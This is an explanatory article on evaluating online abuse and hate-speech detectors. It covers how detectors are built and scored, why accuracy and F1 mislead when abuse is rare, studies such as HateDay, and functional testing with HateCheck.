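# Evaluating abuse-detection systems beyond accuracy: robustness, fairness and transfer to new settings

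## How an abuse detector is built, used and scored

Abuse detection is the automatic classification of text as abusive or not. It is automated because people post far more than anyone could check by hand. Social media platforms use it to remove posts or pass them to moderators, newspapers use it on reader comments, and social scientists use it to measure how hostile public debate has become. Modern research on the task began in the early 2010s, and each generation of language technology has scored higher on the standard datasets. Researchers nearly always get these scores by holding back part of a dataset, running the detector on it and reporting a single number such as accuracy or F1. How useful that number is depends on what counts as abuse, how the detector reaches a decision, and what someone wants to do with the result.

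### What counts as abuse

*Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a survey of the field (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020), uses "abusive" for any language that could offend, demean or marginalise another person. This definition covers several narrower terms, which overlap.

Hate speech is abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. "Women are too dim to drive" is a mild example. Which groups are protected depends on who writes the rule. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lists race, religious affiliation, caste, disability, sex and serious disease among its protected characteristics. Offensive language is a broader category that covers anything rude or obscene. "You're an idiot" is offensive, but it doesn't target a group. Toxicity is defined partly by a comment's effect. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the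 best-known toxicity detector, defines a toxic comment in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave a discussion. "Nobody here wants your opinion, go away" would qualify, though it contains no swearword and mentions no group.

Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, treats hate speech as a subset of abuse, and abuse as a subset of toxic content, which also includes spam and sexually explicit text. Datasets divide these categories differently. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, describe some datasets that sort posts into hate speech, offensive language or neither. Others are labelled in stages, first for whether a post is offensive, then for whether it has a target,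 then for whether the target is a person or a group. Two detectors with the same score may therefore have performed different tasks, which is a separate problem from the disputes over how to define each category.

### Three kinds of system

The traditional detector is a classifier that learns from posts people have already labelled. Until about 2017, by Röttger's account, researchers mostly used simple models such as logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs. Logistic regression gives each word a weight, which is high if the word turns up mainly in abusive training posts. It adds up the weights of the words in a new post and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

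score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁ is the number of times the first word occurs, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. A slur carries the same weight whether the writer is using it or complaining about it, which is one reason these models flagged so many harmless posts. Since 2019 most classifiers have built on BERT, a neural network that learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in large amounts of text. Researchers then train it further on labelled posts, a step called fine-tuning. BERT's representation of each word depends on the words around it, so the same slur can contribute differently in different sentences. The output is still a score between 0 and 1.

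A commercial scoring service lets its users detect abuse without training a model. Jigsaw's Perspective API, which opened in 2017, takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, with separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service. Hartmann and colleagues reject reading a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, but the API will keep appearing in evaluations because so much published research relies on it.

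Platforms are now turning to large language models, which take the written policy as part of their input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system at Meta. The prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the post. The model generates reasoning and then a verdict, and the probability it assigns to the verdict "violation" serves as the score. These probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model states it. Liu and colleagues obtained more graded scores by generating several passages of reasoning for the same post and averaging the results.

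Some language-model systems give a verdict instead of a score. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several that companies offer for moderation. Google's ShieldGemma does give a score, the probability that a post violates a given policy, which it calculates from the model's relative preference for "Yes" over "No". Meta's LlamaGuard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and a hazard category.

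When a detector outputs a score, someone must choose a threshold above which the system flags a post. Coral Project's comment-section add-on, *talk plugin toxic comments*, rejects any comment with a Perspective score above 0.8 by default, though the site's owner can change the setting. Chance and Chang used thresholds of 0.7 for Perspective's identity-attack score and 0.5 for ShieldGemma's probability. With a higher threshold, the system flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse, so choosing a threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers choose thresholds study by study and often do not report them. LlamaGuard gives a verdict without a score, so it has no threshold to adjust.

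### Three uses

When removal is automatic, the detector's flag alone decides whether a post comes down. Meta's *How technology detects violations* attributes most removals on Facebook and Instagram to software acting on its own, often before anyone has seen the post. The most important measure is then precision, which Meta's *Precision* page defines as the percentage of posts acted on that really did break the rules. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. These figures cover every kind of violation, including nudity and drug sales, and human reviewers' decisions as well as automatic ones, so they don't directly measure abuse detection. They also don't show how much abuse the company missed.

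When software picks posts for human review, the order of the queue matters more than any cut-off score. Meta ranks posts by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate a policy. An abuse detector's score mainly helps estimate the last of these. If a team can read 500 posts a day, a good detector puts as much abuse as possible into the first 500, regardless of whether those posts score 0.6 or 0.9.

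The third use is to estimate how much abuse there is. Prevalence normally means the share of posts that are abusive, but platforms tend to measure the share of views, so widely seen posts count for more. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring pollutants in air, since it involves sampling what people saw and labelling how much of it should not have been there. A detector can help with both the sampling and the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) presents a system in which risky and widely seen posts are more likely to enter the daily sample, and a language model labels the sampled posts. Oversampling these posts would inflate the estimate, so the usual correction is to weight each sampled view by one over its chance of selection.

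When a detector is used to estimate the amount of abuse, mistakes on single posts matter little as long as they cancel out. A detector that misses twenty abusive posts and wrongly flags twenty harmless ones still gets the total right, though it would be a poor tool for removing posts. Errors that lean in one direction bias the estimate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

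### The standard evaluation

Researchers begin by collecting posts. Abuse is rare enough that a random sample contains little of it, so most teams search for posts with slurs or other keywords likely to turn up abuse, as Kiritchenko and colleagues describe. Annotators then label each post. Often several annotators label the same post, and the majority's answer becomes the gold label, which is treated as correct from then on. In one dataset, a statement instead counted as hate speech if a single annotator labeled it that way. Good labels take a long time to produce. Liu and colleagues report that at Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, training the expert reviewers takes a couple of months, and the reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week.

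Researchers then split the posts, typically assigning 80 percent at random to a training set, 10 percent to a validation set and 10 percent to a held-out test set. The training procedure adjusts the model until its scores fit the gold labels in the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and to fix the threshold. Finally, they run the detector on the test set and count how often its output matches the gold label. The test posts must play no part in the earlier steps, because a detector could then do well by having memorised them. A scoring service or a prompted language model may need no training by its user, but it is tested in the same way.

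Röttger observes that researchers conventionally compare models on one dataset with one metric, and the highest-scoring model becomes the state of the art.

### The basic measures

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 posts, of which 200 are abusive. At the chosen threshold the detector flags 240. Crossing the gold labels with the detector's decisions gives a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
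|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Not abusive | 80 (false positives) | 720 (true negatives) | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The common measures are all ratios of these counts, or averages of such ratios.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all posts classified correctly | (160 + 720) / 1,000 | 0.88 |
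| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are abusive | 160 / 240 | 0.67 |
| Recall | Share of abusive posts that are flagged | 160 / 200 | 0.80 |
| False-negative rate | Share of abusive posts that are missed | 40 / 200 | 0.20 |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-abusive posts that are flagged | 80 / 800 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the shares classified correctly in each class | (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 | 0.85 |
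| F1 (abusive class) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) | 0.73 |
| Macro F1 | Mean of the F1 scores of both classes | (0.73 + 0.92) / 2 | 0.83 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.55. Macro F1 is ten points higher than F1 here because the detector does better on the non-abusive class, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.90. If a paper reports "F1" without naming the class, readers have to guess which figure it is.

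The same mistakes can look trivial or serious depending on the denominator. Meta found that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. Its precision figures for mid-2026 imply that 8 or 9 percent of its enforcement actions were wrong. The periods differ, but most of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of everything people posted and the second is a share of only what Meta acted on.

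The table also shows what happens if someone uses the detector to estimate prevalence. It flags 24 percent of the posts when 20 percent are abusive. The flagged share equals prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate, and solving for prevalence gives a correction:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

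This gives the right answer if recall and the false-positive rate are the same on the posts being counted as on the test set.

Every figure so far was calculated at a single threshold. Two other measures use the scores themselves, so they suit the review queue better. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random abusive post scores higher than a random non-abusive one, so random scoring gives 0.5. If three abusive posts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.2, the abusive post scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and AUC is 0.83. Average precision is the mean of the precision values calculated at each abusive post, going down the ranking from the highest score. In the example these values are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and their mean is 0.92. Unlike AUC, average precision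 depends on how common abuse is in the test set.

A detector can rank content well overall and still be useless at the threshold where it has to operate. On one of their tasks, Liu and colleagues measured an area under the precision-recall curve, a close relative of average precision, of 0.77. Yet if nine in ten flags had to be right, the system could catch only 5 percent of the violating content. After they had the model give a first verdict, check specific points and then decide again, the area rose to 0.89 and the share caught rose to 59 percent. For a platform that removes posts automatically, the share caught at that precision matters far more than the area.

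### From the score to a conclusion

A random split makes the test posts a fair sample of the dataset, so the detector's score on them estimates how it would do on further posts collected and labelled in the same way. If the test set has 200 abusive posts, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of five to six percentage points.

Detectors are built for use on posts from outside their dataset. Röttger contrasts high published scores with press reports that Facebook removed anti-racist posts and left misogynistic and homophobic ones up for weeks. Splitting one dataset into training and test posts may partly explain the gap, because both sets share the dataset's quirks. If a keyword search brought in a certain word mostly in abusive posts, a detector that flags every post containing the word will score well on both sets. Labels can have a similar effect. Hartmann and colleagues point out that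 when Perspective does well on a toxicity benchmark, the benchmark's labels usually descend from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's own training data. The score then shows that Perspective follows the scheme but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. These problems make it unclear what a good held-out score implies about performance on posts from outside the dataset.

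## Why accuracy and F1 mislead when abuse is rare

Abuse makes up a large share of many benchmarks but a tiny share of what people post. A detector's precision and F1 therefore fall sharply when it moves from such a benchmark to everyday use, even if its error rates on abusive and non-abusive posts stay the same.

### One detector, two samples

A hypothetical detector has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on both a benchmark of 10,000 posts, 30 percent of them abusive, and a set of 100,000 ordinary posts, 0.7 percent of them abusive.

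| | Benchmark | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 3,000 | 700 |
| Abusive posts flagged | 2,550 | 595 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 350 | 4,965 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 94.9% |
| Precision | 88% | 10.7% |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

On the ordinary posts, the detector still catches 85 in every 100 abusive posts and wrongly flags 5 in every 100 harmless ones. But there are now 142 harmless posts for each abusive one, up from about two, so wrong flags outnumber right ones by eight to one. Accuracy still goes up, because the detector is right more often about harmless posts than about abusive ones, and harmless posts now make up nearly all of the sample. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.3 percent accurate.

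The calculation fits on one line:

right flags / wrong flags = (recall / false-positive rate) × (abusive posts / harmless posts)

Recall divided by the false-positive rate is 0.85 / 0.05 = 17 in both samples. Multiplying this by the ratio of abusive to harmless posts gives 17 × 3/7 = 7.3 right flags for each wrong one on the benchmark, and 17 × 7/993 = 0.12 on ordinary posts. If recall stayed the same at a prevalence of 0.7 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.6 percent for half the flags to be right. It would have to fall to 0.07 percent, or one wrong flag per 1,500 harmless posts, for nine in ten to be right. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about five of the benchmark's 7,000 harmless posts. The count could easily be two or nine by chance, so the benchmark is too small to show whether a detector meets this standard.

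### Why benchmarks contain so much abuse

If 0.7 percent of posts are abusive, a team sampling at random would have to label about 143,000 posts to find 1,000 abusive ones. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that fewer than 3 percent of Twitter posts are hateful. In a widely used dataset by Waseem and Hovy, the share is 31 percent. At that rate, the team would have to label only about 3,200 posts to find 1,000.

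Building a dataset by searching for keywords, the usual shortcut, also affects recall and the false-positive rate. Hateful posts without any of the listed words never enter the dataset, so recall is measured only on abuse that contains them. The harmless posts in the dataset contain the same words as the hateful ones. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a tweet objecting to the word "black" as a label. Such posts are harder to tell from abuse than harmless posts without those words, so a detector may wrongly flag a larger share of harmless posts on a benchmark than on a platform. The calculation above assumes that both rates stay the same, but either could change in practice.

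Rahman and colleagues tried a compromise called pooling, borrowed from research on search engines. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets and ran them on a large random collection of tweets. They then drew a random sample to label from the tweets that at least one classifier scored above a threshold. About 14.1 percent of the sample were hateful. They estimated the dataset's relative coverage, a measure of the breadth of hate it contains, at 14.6 percent, against 10.4 percent for the best earlier dataset. Existing detectors did far worse on it than on their original datasets. Pooling finds a wider range of hate than a word list does, but the proportion of hate in the resulting dataset is still many times higher than in an ordinary day's posts.

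### What F1 leaves out

In terms of the counts in a confusion matrix, F1 for the abusive class is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP of false positives and FN of false negatives. A wrong flag and a missed post therefore count equally. Few users would weigh them that way. For a newspaper that deletes comments automatically, a wrong flag silences a reader, while for a team looking for death threats it costs a few seconds of reading.

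F1 also measures performance at a single threshold, and the best threshold depends on prevalence. Suppose that raising the example detector's threshold cuts its recall to 0.50 and its false-positive rate to 0.005. On the benchmark, F1 drops from 0.86 to 0.66, so a team tuning the detector there would keep the lower threshold. The higher threshold would work better on the platform, where it raises F1 on ordinary posts from 0.19 to 0.45 and precision from 11 to 41 percent.

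Macro F1 makes the result look better than it is. On ordinary posts, at the original threshold, nine in ten flags are wrong, but readers can't tell that from the macro F1 of 0.58 alone. That score is the average of an F1 of 0.97 for the non-abusive class and 0.19 for the abusive class. A system that never flagged anything would score 0.50.

### HateDay: a random day on Twitter

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on a sample with realistic prevalence. The researchers started with nearly every tweet posted in 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million in all. After dropping retweets, they drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They drew another 20,000 from each of four countries whose users tweet mostly in English: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.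 This gave them 240,000 tweets.

Three annotators followed detailed guidelines to label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, with the majority label kept. Each team of three first practised on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached 0.7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All three then agreed on 93.4 percent of the tweets, but this figure overstates how reliable the labels are, because most tweets are plainly neutral and therefore easy to agree on.

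On average 0.7 percent of tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2 percent in Kenya to 1.7 percent in India. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful ones.

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective, two small language models and publicly available classifiers on the HateDay tweets and, for comparison, on academic hate speech datasets and HateCheck, a set of functional tests. Averaged over models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2 percent on HateCheck, 40 percent on the academic datasets and 9.4 percent on HateDay. No detector exceeded 50 percent in both precision and recall for any language or country. The highest F1 was 0.47, for India.

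The main source of wrong flags was offensive language that wasn't hateful. On average, it accounted for 32.3 percent of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In Arabic, English and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Offensive tweets share swearwords with hate speech, and they are so common that even a small error rate produces many wrong flags. Other highly ranked tweets quoted hate to question it, or were replies whose meaning depended on the tweet above.

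### How much of the gap is due to prevalence

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that results on academic datasets greatly overestimate real-world performance. They chose average precision because it suits data in which one class is rare, and they compared the three figures directly. But average precision itself falls as the rare class becomes rarer. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing evaluation measures for image analysis, notes that a detector scoring at random has an average precision equal to the prevalence. It also includes a simulated detector for a rare class with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32.

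McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive the connection. Set the threshold at the score of each abusive post in turn and take means over these thresholds. Then

AUC = 1 − mean(false-positive rate)

average precision = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × mean(false-positive rate / share of all posts flagged)

When abuse is rare, nearly all flagged posts may be harmless. The false-positive rate is then almost as large as the share of posts flagged, and average precision drops towards zero. The example detector's two thresholds divide posts into three score bands. If the order within each band is random, the detector ranks posts equally well on both samples, with an AUC of 0.91, but its average precision is 0.88 on the benchmark and 0.27 on ordinary posts.

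A rough calculation suggests that prevalence alone could account for the whole difference between 40 and 9.4 percent. Suppose the scores of hateful and other posts follow two bell curves of equal width. A detector with an average precision of 40 percent on a dataset where 10 percent of posts are hateful would get about 6 percent at a prevalence of 0.7 percent, or about 2 percent if 20 percent of the dataset's posts were hateful. Real scores don't follow bell curves, and the academic datasets vary, so these numbers indicate only the rough size of the effect. Still, both are below the 9.4 percent that Tonneau and colleagues measured. Detectors may well rank ordinary tweets better than benchmark posts, since most ordinary tweets look nothing like hate.

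Perspective's results also point that way for some languages. They are average precision in percent, with 95 percent margins for HateDay:

| Sample | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1 | 37.7 ± 6.0 |
| Spanish | 50.9 | 34.1 ± 6.2 |
| German | 53.6 | 18.8 ± 4.4 |
| Indonesian | 65.5 | 11.1 ± 5.9 |
| Arabic | 18.7 | 10.2 ± 5.6 |
| India | 61.9 | 42.9 ± 5.8 |
| Nigeria | 44.1 | 8.6 ± 6.5 |
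| Kenya | 31.6 | 9.1 ± 6.1 |

In French, average precision barely changed even though hate was far rarer on HateDay, so Perspective must have ranked the ordinary tweets better. In Indonesian, average precision fell by more than four-fifths, so poorer ranking may have contributed.

The figure for functional tests needs the same caution. About seven in ten HateCheck cases are hateful, so random scoring would get around 70 percent. One English classifier scored 65.9 percent, which is no better than chance.

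Prevalence also complicates comparisons between countries. India had the most hate and the highest average precision, while Kenya had the least hate and very low average precision. Tonneau and colleagues propose a different explanation, that detectors do better where academic datasets focus on the groups people actually attack. Across the twelve samples, the correlation between this match and detector performance was 0.76. Political hate, for instance, made up 66 percent of hate in German tweets, but few datasets cover it. With only twelve samples, it is hard to separate this effect from that of prevalence.

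The low figures still describe what a moderator would face, since most of the flags would be mistakes. But the fall from 40 to 9.4 percent doesn't measure how much worse detectors are at ranking ordinary tweets.

HateDay has other limits. It covers only text from one day on one platform, and its Kenyan sample contains just 31 hateful tweets. The language models it tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, were small models from 2024 with 8 billion parameters each. Tonneau and colleagues prompted each model three times per tweet and used the share of "hateful" answers as its score. This allows only four possible scores, so thousands of tweets tie and the ranking can't finely separate posts near the top. These ties may explain some of the classifiers' advantage over the language models. HateDay also cannot show how well platforms' private detectors work, which use an account's history and the surrounding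 conversation.

### Later tests with stronger models

Much of the same team repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). They collected labels for 540,000 tweets from the same day, two-thirds of them drawn at random and the rest in proportion to early engagement. This time they applied Twitter's own policy and found an average prevalence of 0.29 percent across the eight languages. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate, whereas the guidelines for the later audit did not list politics among the protected characteristics. Changing the definition can therefore change prevalence by a factor of two or more, which also changes precision.

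The 2026 audit included GPT-5.1, a far larger model than those in HateDay, and it reached high recall only with very low precision. Greater size and general ability had therefore not removed the problem by late 2025, though GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model. It gave only yes-or-no answers, so it has no average precision figure, and it is unclear how well it would have ranked the tweets. Among detectors that output scores, the best in each language had an average precision between 0.02 (Turkish) and 0.31 (French).

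Other recent evaluations report much better numbers on samples with far more abuse. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and several other models on posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. The proprietary models had a recall of 72 to 98 percent and passed 93 to 99 percent of harmless posts. The test for rudeness used 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude and 786 random posts without a label, so about 40 percent of the sample was labelled rude.

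At a prevalence of 0.7 percent, a model with a recall of 95 percent would have a precision of 9 percent if it wrongly flagged 7 percent of harmless posts, and 40 percent if it wrongly flagged 1 percent. That six-point difference decides whether the model is usable. The sample is also too small to show whether a model is usable. Even if all 786 random posts were harmless and a model flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.38 percent, by the usual 95 percent bound. At that rate, more than a third of its flags on ordinary posts would be wrong.

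ModerationBench, another Bluesky benchmark, keeps its random posts separate from its other three parts, which are posts that moderators had labelled, unlabelled posts that closely resemble them, and posts from verified organisations. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that 2.7 percent of the random posts are harmful by the benchmark's labels, which cover many kinds of harm besides abuse. Bluesky's own moderators had labelled only 0.6 percent, so a platform's labels can miss most of what a careful annotator would mark. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) merged all four parts in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, which produced a dataset with 30 percent harmful posts. A high F1 on the merged set is little guide to how a detector would perform on a platform's own traffic. With the example detector's error rates, precision would be 88 percent on the merged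 set and 32 percent on the random posts.

### Recall for a fixed amount of reading

The 2026 audit found that half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent that the detector scored highest. Since only about 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, only around one in twenty of those high-scoring tweets was. The detector is therefore useless for removing posts automatically, but it is quite useful for prioritizing posts for human review.

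A review-budget curve shows this directly. It plots the share of posts that people read against the share of abuse they find. Tonneau and colleagues derived the curve for HateDay from precision and recall:

share of posts to read = recall × prevalence / precision

The example detector's precision is 0.85 × 0.007 / 0.107 = 5.6 percent. At the higher threshold, the team reads 0.85 percent of posts and finds half the abuse. Finding 85 percent of the abuse takes more than six times as much reading.

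On HateDay, finding more than 80 percent of the hate with the best available detector required reviewing at least 10 percent of all tweets. For English, 10 percent is 5.1 million tweets a day. Reviewing 1 percent of tweets uncovered 20 to 40 percent of the hate in most languages and countries. In Turkish, reviewing 10 percent uncovered only about 40 percent.

When abuse is rare, the share of posts a detector flags depends almost entirely on how many harmless posts score above its threshold. If prevalence fell from 0.7 to 0.2 percent, the example detector would still flag 5.2 percent of posts and catch 85 percent of the abuse. Recall at a fixed budget is therefore easier to compare between samples than average precision, as long as abuse is rare in all of them.

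Counting posts gives a tweet nobody saw the same weight as one that thousands shared. In the 2026 audit, two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or reposts within ten minutes, while 11 percent of hateful tweets attracted 80 percent of the engagement. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a review queue that ranked tweets by both score and early engagement. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, review would have prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80 percent of exposure in all eight languages would have cost 7.9 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue, compared with 16.6 percent for reviewing 80 percent of hateful tweets regardless of engagement. The simulation had three people check each tweet, which raised the estimated cost, but it also assumed that they recognised all the hate they read.

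### Putting a price on mistakes

Expected cost makes the trade-off between errors explicit. Count a wrong flag as one unit and a missed abusive post as k units:

cost = false positives + k × false negatives

If a missed abusive post counts as much as k false alarms, the example detector's weighted error total on the 100,000 ordinary posts is 4,965 + 105k at the lower threshold and 497 + 350k at the higher one. Flagging nothing gives a total of 700k. The total is lowest with no flagging if k is below 1.4, with the higher threshold if k is between 1.4 and 18, and with the lower threshold if k is above 18. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally (k = 1), so flagging nothing has the highest accuracy of the three.

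It is hard to agree on k because a missed death threat is worse than a missed insult, and wrongly deleting a post is worse than wrongly sending it to a reviewer. No single value fits every case, but an evaluation can report which threshold or detector causes the least harm at each of a range of values, as above, so that readers can apply their own.

The choice between AUC and average precision also depends on which errors are more serious. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting a misordered pair of neighbours in the ranking improves AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but improves average precision more if the pair is near the top. Average precision therefore suits cases where wrong flags are more serious. If misses are more serious, abusive posts with low scores matter more, however rare abuse is.

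Average precision has a further drawback when a test pools several populations. In a simulation by McDermott and colleagues, positive cases made up 5 percent of one group and 1 percent of another. Choosing model changes by average precision favoured the first group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it lowered AUC for the second. A team that pooled Indian and Kenyan tweets could run into the same problem, so it should report results for each sample separately.

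### Matthews correlation

Some researchers prefer the Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between the gold labels and the detector's decisions:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TN is the number of true negatives. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and random flagging gives about 0. A program that never flags anything gets 0 by convention, whereas accuracy gives it a high score when abuse is rare. But the measure depends on prevalence and on one threshold. For the example detector, it falls from 0.81 on the benchmark to 0.29 on ordinary posts, or to 0.45 with the higher threshold. It is a better single number than accuracy or macro F1, but a platform can't tell from it how many flags will be wrong or how much abuse will get through.

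### Whether scores can serve as probabilities

A detector is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80 percent of the posts scoring 0.8 are abusive. If missing an abusive post is k times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, flagging every post with a calibrated score above 1 / (1 + k) minimizes the expected harm from errors. For k = 9, the threshold is 0.1.

A detector calibrated at one prevalence is miscalibrated at another. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a benchmark where 30 percent of posts are abusive. A score of 0.9 then means the odds of abuse are 9 to 1. Moving to a prevalence of 0.7 percent multiplies those odds by (7/993) / (3/7) = 0.016, so the probability of abuse falls to about 0.13. A platform that knows its own prevalence can correct every score this way, as long as its abusive posts look like the benchmark's abusive posts and its harmless posts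 look like the benchmark's harmless ones. Otherwise, it has to recalibrate the detector on a sample of its own posts.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the system's score and the outcome, which is 1 for abuse and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. When abuse is rare, the Brier score has the same weakness as accuracy. If 0.7% of posts are abusive, giving every post a score of 0 yields 0.007, which looks excellent. Researchers should compare a system's Brier score with the one they would get by giving every post the same score.

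Mazzoni and Failla tested whether a model's confidence could be used to choose which posts need human review. They studied two models, Jev and Laya, that read a written policy and return a choice or a probability instead of text. For each model, they measured the share of decisions with a reported confidence of at least 0.8 and the accuracy of those decisions. Jev's confidence helped select posts for review in several settings, although it was not consistently calibrated, and Laya's was less useful. A detector's confidence can therefore rank its decisions from safest to riskiest even when the confidence values are wrong. That ranking is enough to order a review queue, but a rule that acts on every post above 0.8 needs the values themselves to be accurate.

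### How many abusive posts a test needs

Recall depends only on the abusive posts, so even a test set of 20,000 posts can contain too few of them to estimate it precisely. If a detector caught 26 of the 31 hateful tweets in the Kenyan sample, its recall would be 0.84, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.67 to 0.93. Narrowing the margin to five to six points would take 200 abusive posts. Finding that many would mean labelling about 29,000 random posts at a prevalence of 0.7 percent, and well over 100,000 at Kenya's rate.

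Average precision is even less stable, because a few harmless posts near the top of the ranking can change it a lot. According to *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of evaluation measures, precision-recall curves are imprecise when samples are small and one class is rare. On English tweets in HateDay, Perspective scored 10.1 ± 3.5 and the best open classifier 9.0 ± 3.9, a difference too small to justify preferring either. The margins on the academic datasets were around 0.3 points, so those results look far more certain even though they come from the wrong kind of sample. Labelling more posts helps only slowly, since the 2026 audit found just 706 hateful tweets among 240,000 random ones in eight languages, and only 32 of the 706 were in Portuguese.

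*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a weighted oversampling method for estimating prevalence that takes less labeling. The same weights would give estimates of precision and recall for ordinary posts. The sample must still include some low-scoring posts, because the missed abuse is among them. If one such post has a weight of 5,000 and turns out to be abusive, it adds 5,000 missed posts to the estimate, so the margin of error has to account for the weights.

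## Testing one ability at a time

Precision and recall on ordinary posts measure how many mistakes a detector makes, but not what kind. A developer who learns that 60 percent of flags are wrong still doesn't know whether the detector is reacting to swearwords, quotations or the names of minority groups. Functional tests are designed to identify the cause. Each is a set of short cases that share a gold label and check one ability. A test of negation might contain only harmless sentences, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and the result is the share that the detector leaves unflagged.

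The idea comes from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with a specification, without looking at the code. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to language technology in CheckList, a framework published in 2020. Some CheckList tests use templates to generate cases with known answers, while others alter existing texts and check how the output changes, which works even on unlabelled texts (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022, *Checking HATECHECK*). HateCheck, the test suite that most later work on hate speech builds on, relies on cases with known answers.

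### How HateCheck was built

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) started with a list of 59 abilities that a detector might need, drawn partly from earlier research and partly from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Most interviewees had been targets of such hate themselves. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful post to criticise it, so *HATECHECK* includes two tests of this kind of counter-speech.

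HateCheck tests 29 of the 59 abilities considered for it. Each had to be testable with a single piece of English text, which ruled out images and conversations, and its test cases needed clear gold labels. Humour failed the second condition because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

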